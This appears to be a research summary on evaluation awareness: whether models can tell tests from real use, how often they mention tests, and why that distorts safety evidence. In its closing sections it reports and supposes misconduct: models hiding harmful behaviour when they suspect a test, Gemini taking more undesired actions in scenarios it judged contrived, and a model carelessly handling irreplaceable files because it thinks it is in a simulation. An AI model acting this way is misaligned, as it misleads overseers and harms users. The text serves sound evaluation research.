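Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read the records and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another.

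The AUROC, here the chance that a model scores a random test higher than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each did better than the same company's older ones.

Part of this ability has little to do with recognizing tests. Every judge rated real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural, and which model wrote a session explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues only partly corrected for this.

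A model that is good at ranking tests above real conversations can still misjudge how likely a given conversation is to be a test. More than half of the records in the benchmark were tests. Suppose a model correctly flags 80 percent of tests and wrongly flags 20 percent of real conversations, and that only one conversation in 1,000 is a test. A flagged conversation then has a 0.4 percent chance of being a test. A model that ignored this base rate would suspect tests far too often. But tests may make up a large share of certain unusual requests, so the overall rate is not the right prior for every conversation.

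### How often models mention a test

Models can also raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Available figures for how often this happens vary widely. Li and colleagues collect several from developers and testers, and Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives more in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds a count based on 3,000 answers from each of six open models.

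| Model and setting | Share showing awareness of a test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tests for scheming | Up to about 33% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1–2% | Hobbhahn |
| Experimental model trained by reinforcement learning | 20.6% | Hobbhahn |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from earlier to later in training | 20% rising to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Six open models, questions from an honesty test | At most 6.1%, nearly all of it weak or ambiguous | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* |

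The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably come from different tests or different ways of counting, so a single rate means little on its own. A contrived story about an AI discovering a plan to replace it is more likely to make a model suspect it is being tested than an ordinary factual question is. The rise during the training of Sonnet 4.5 is more informative because it was measured in one model over time.

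All these counts are lower bounds. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models extremely rarely mentioned being tested during its tasks, but notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues report that models without a reasoning mode mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, yet do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested. Other researchers have found signals of test awareness in the internal activity of such models.

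### What suspicion does to the evidence

If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 80 percent of tests and 10 percent of real conversations, testers will observe harm in 0.2 percent of tests, while users will experience it in 0.9 percent of real conversations. The tests would understate the rate of harm by a factor of 4.5, and running more of them would not correct the error.

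There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Comparing behaviour with and without the awareness is more informative than counting how often a model mentions being tested.

But suspecting a test does not always improve behaviour. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* found that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when its reasoning identified a situation as contrived. It typically treated the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. A test could then overstate the danger. A model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for, as well as on whether it notices the test.

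The same problem limits the experiments on gambles and enormous payoffs. A model asked to price a St. Petersburg game has little reason to think that real money is at stake, so its answer may show how it solves puzzles about risk rather than how it would spend a company's budget.

Results on contrived situations suggest that AI systems could behave worse when they suspect a test. For example, a model managing someone's files may be careless with irreplaceable ones if it concludes from today's date that the whole job is a simulation. Readers of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* joked about the opposite effect, that people could keep AI systems well behaved by making the world so strange that the systems always suspected a test.
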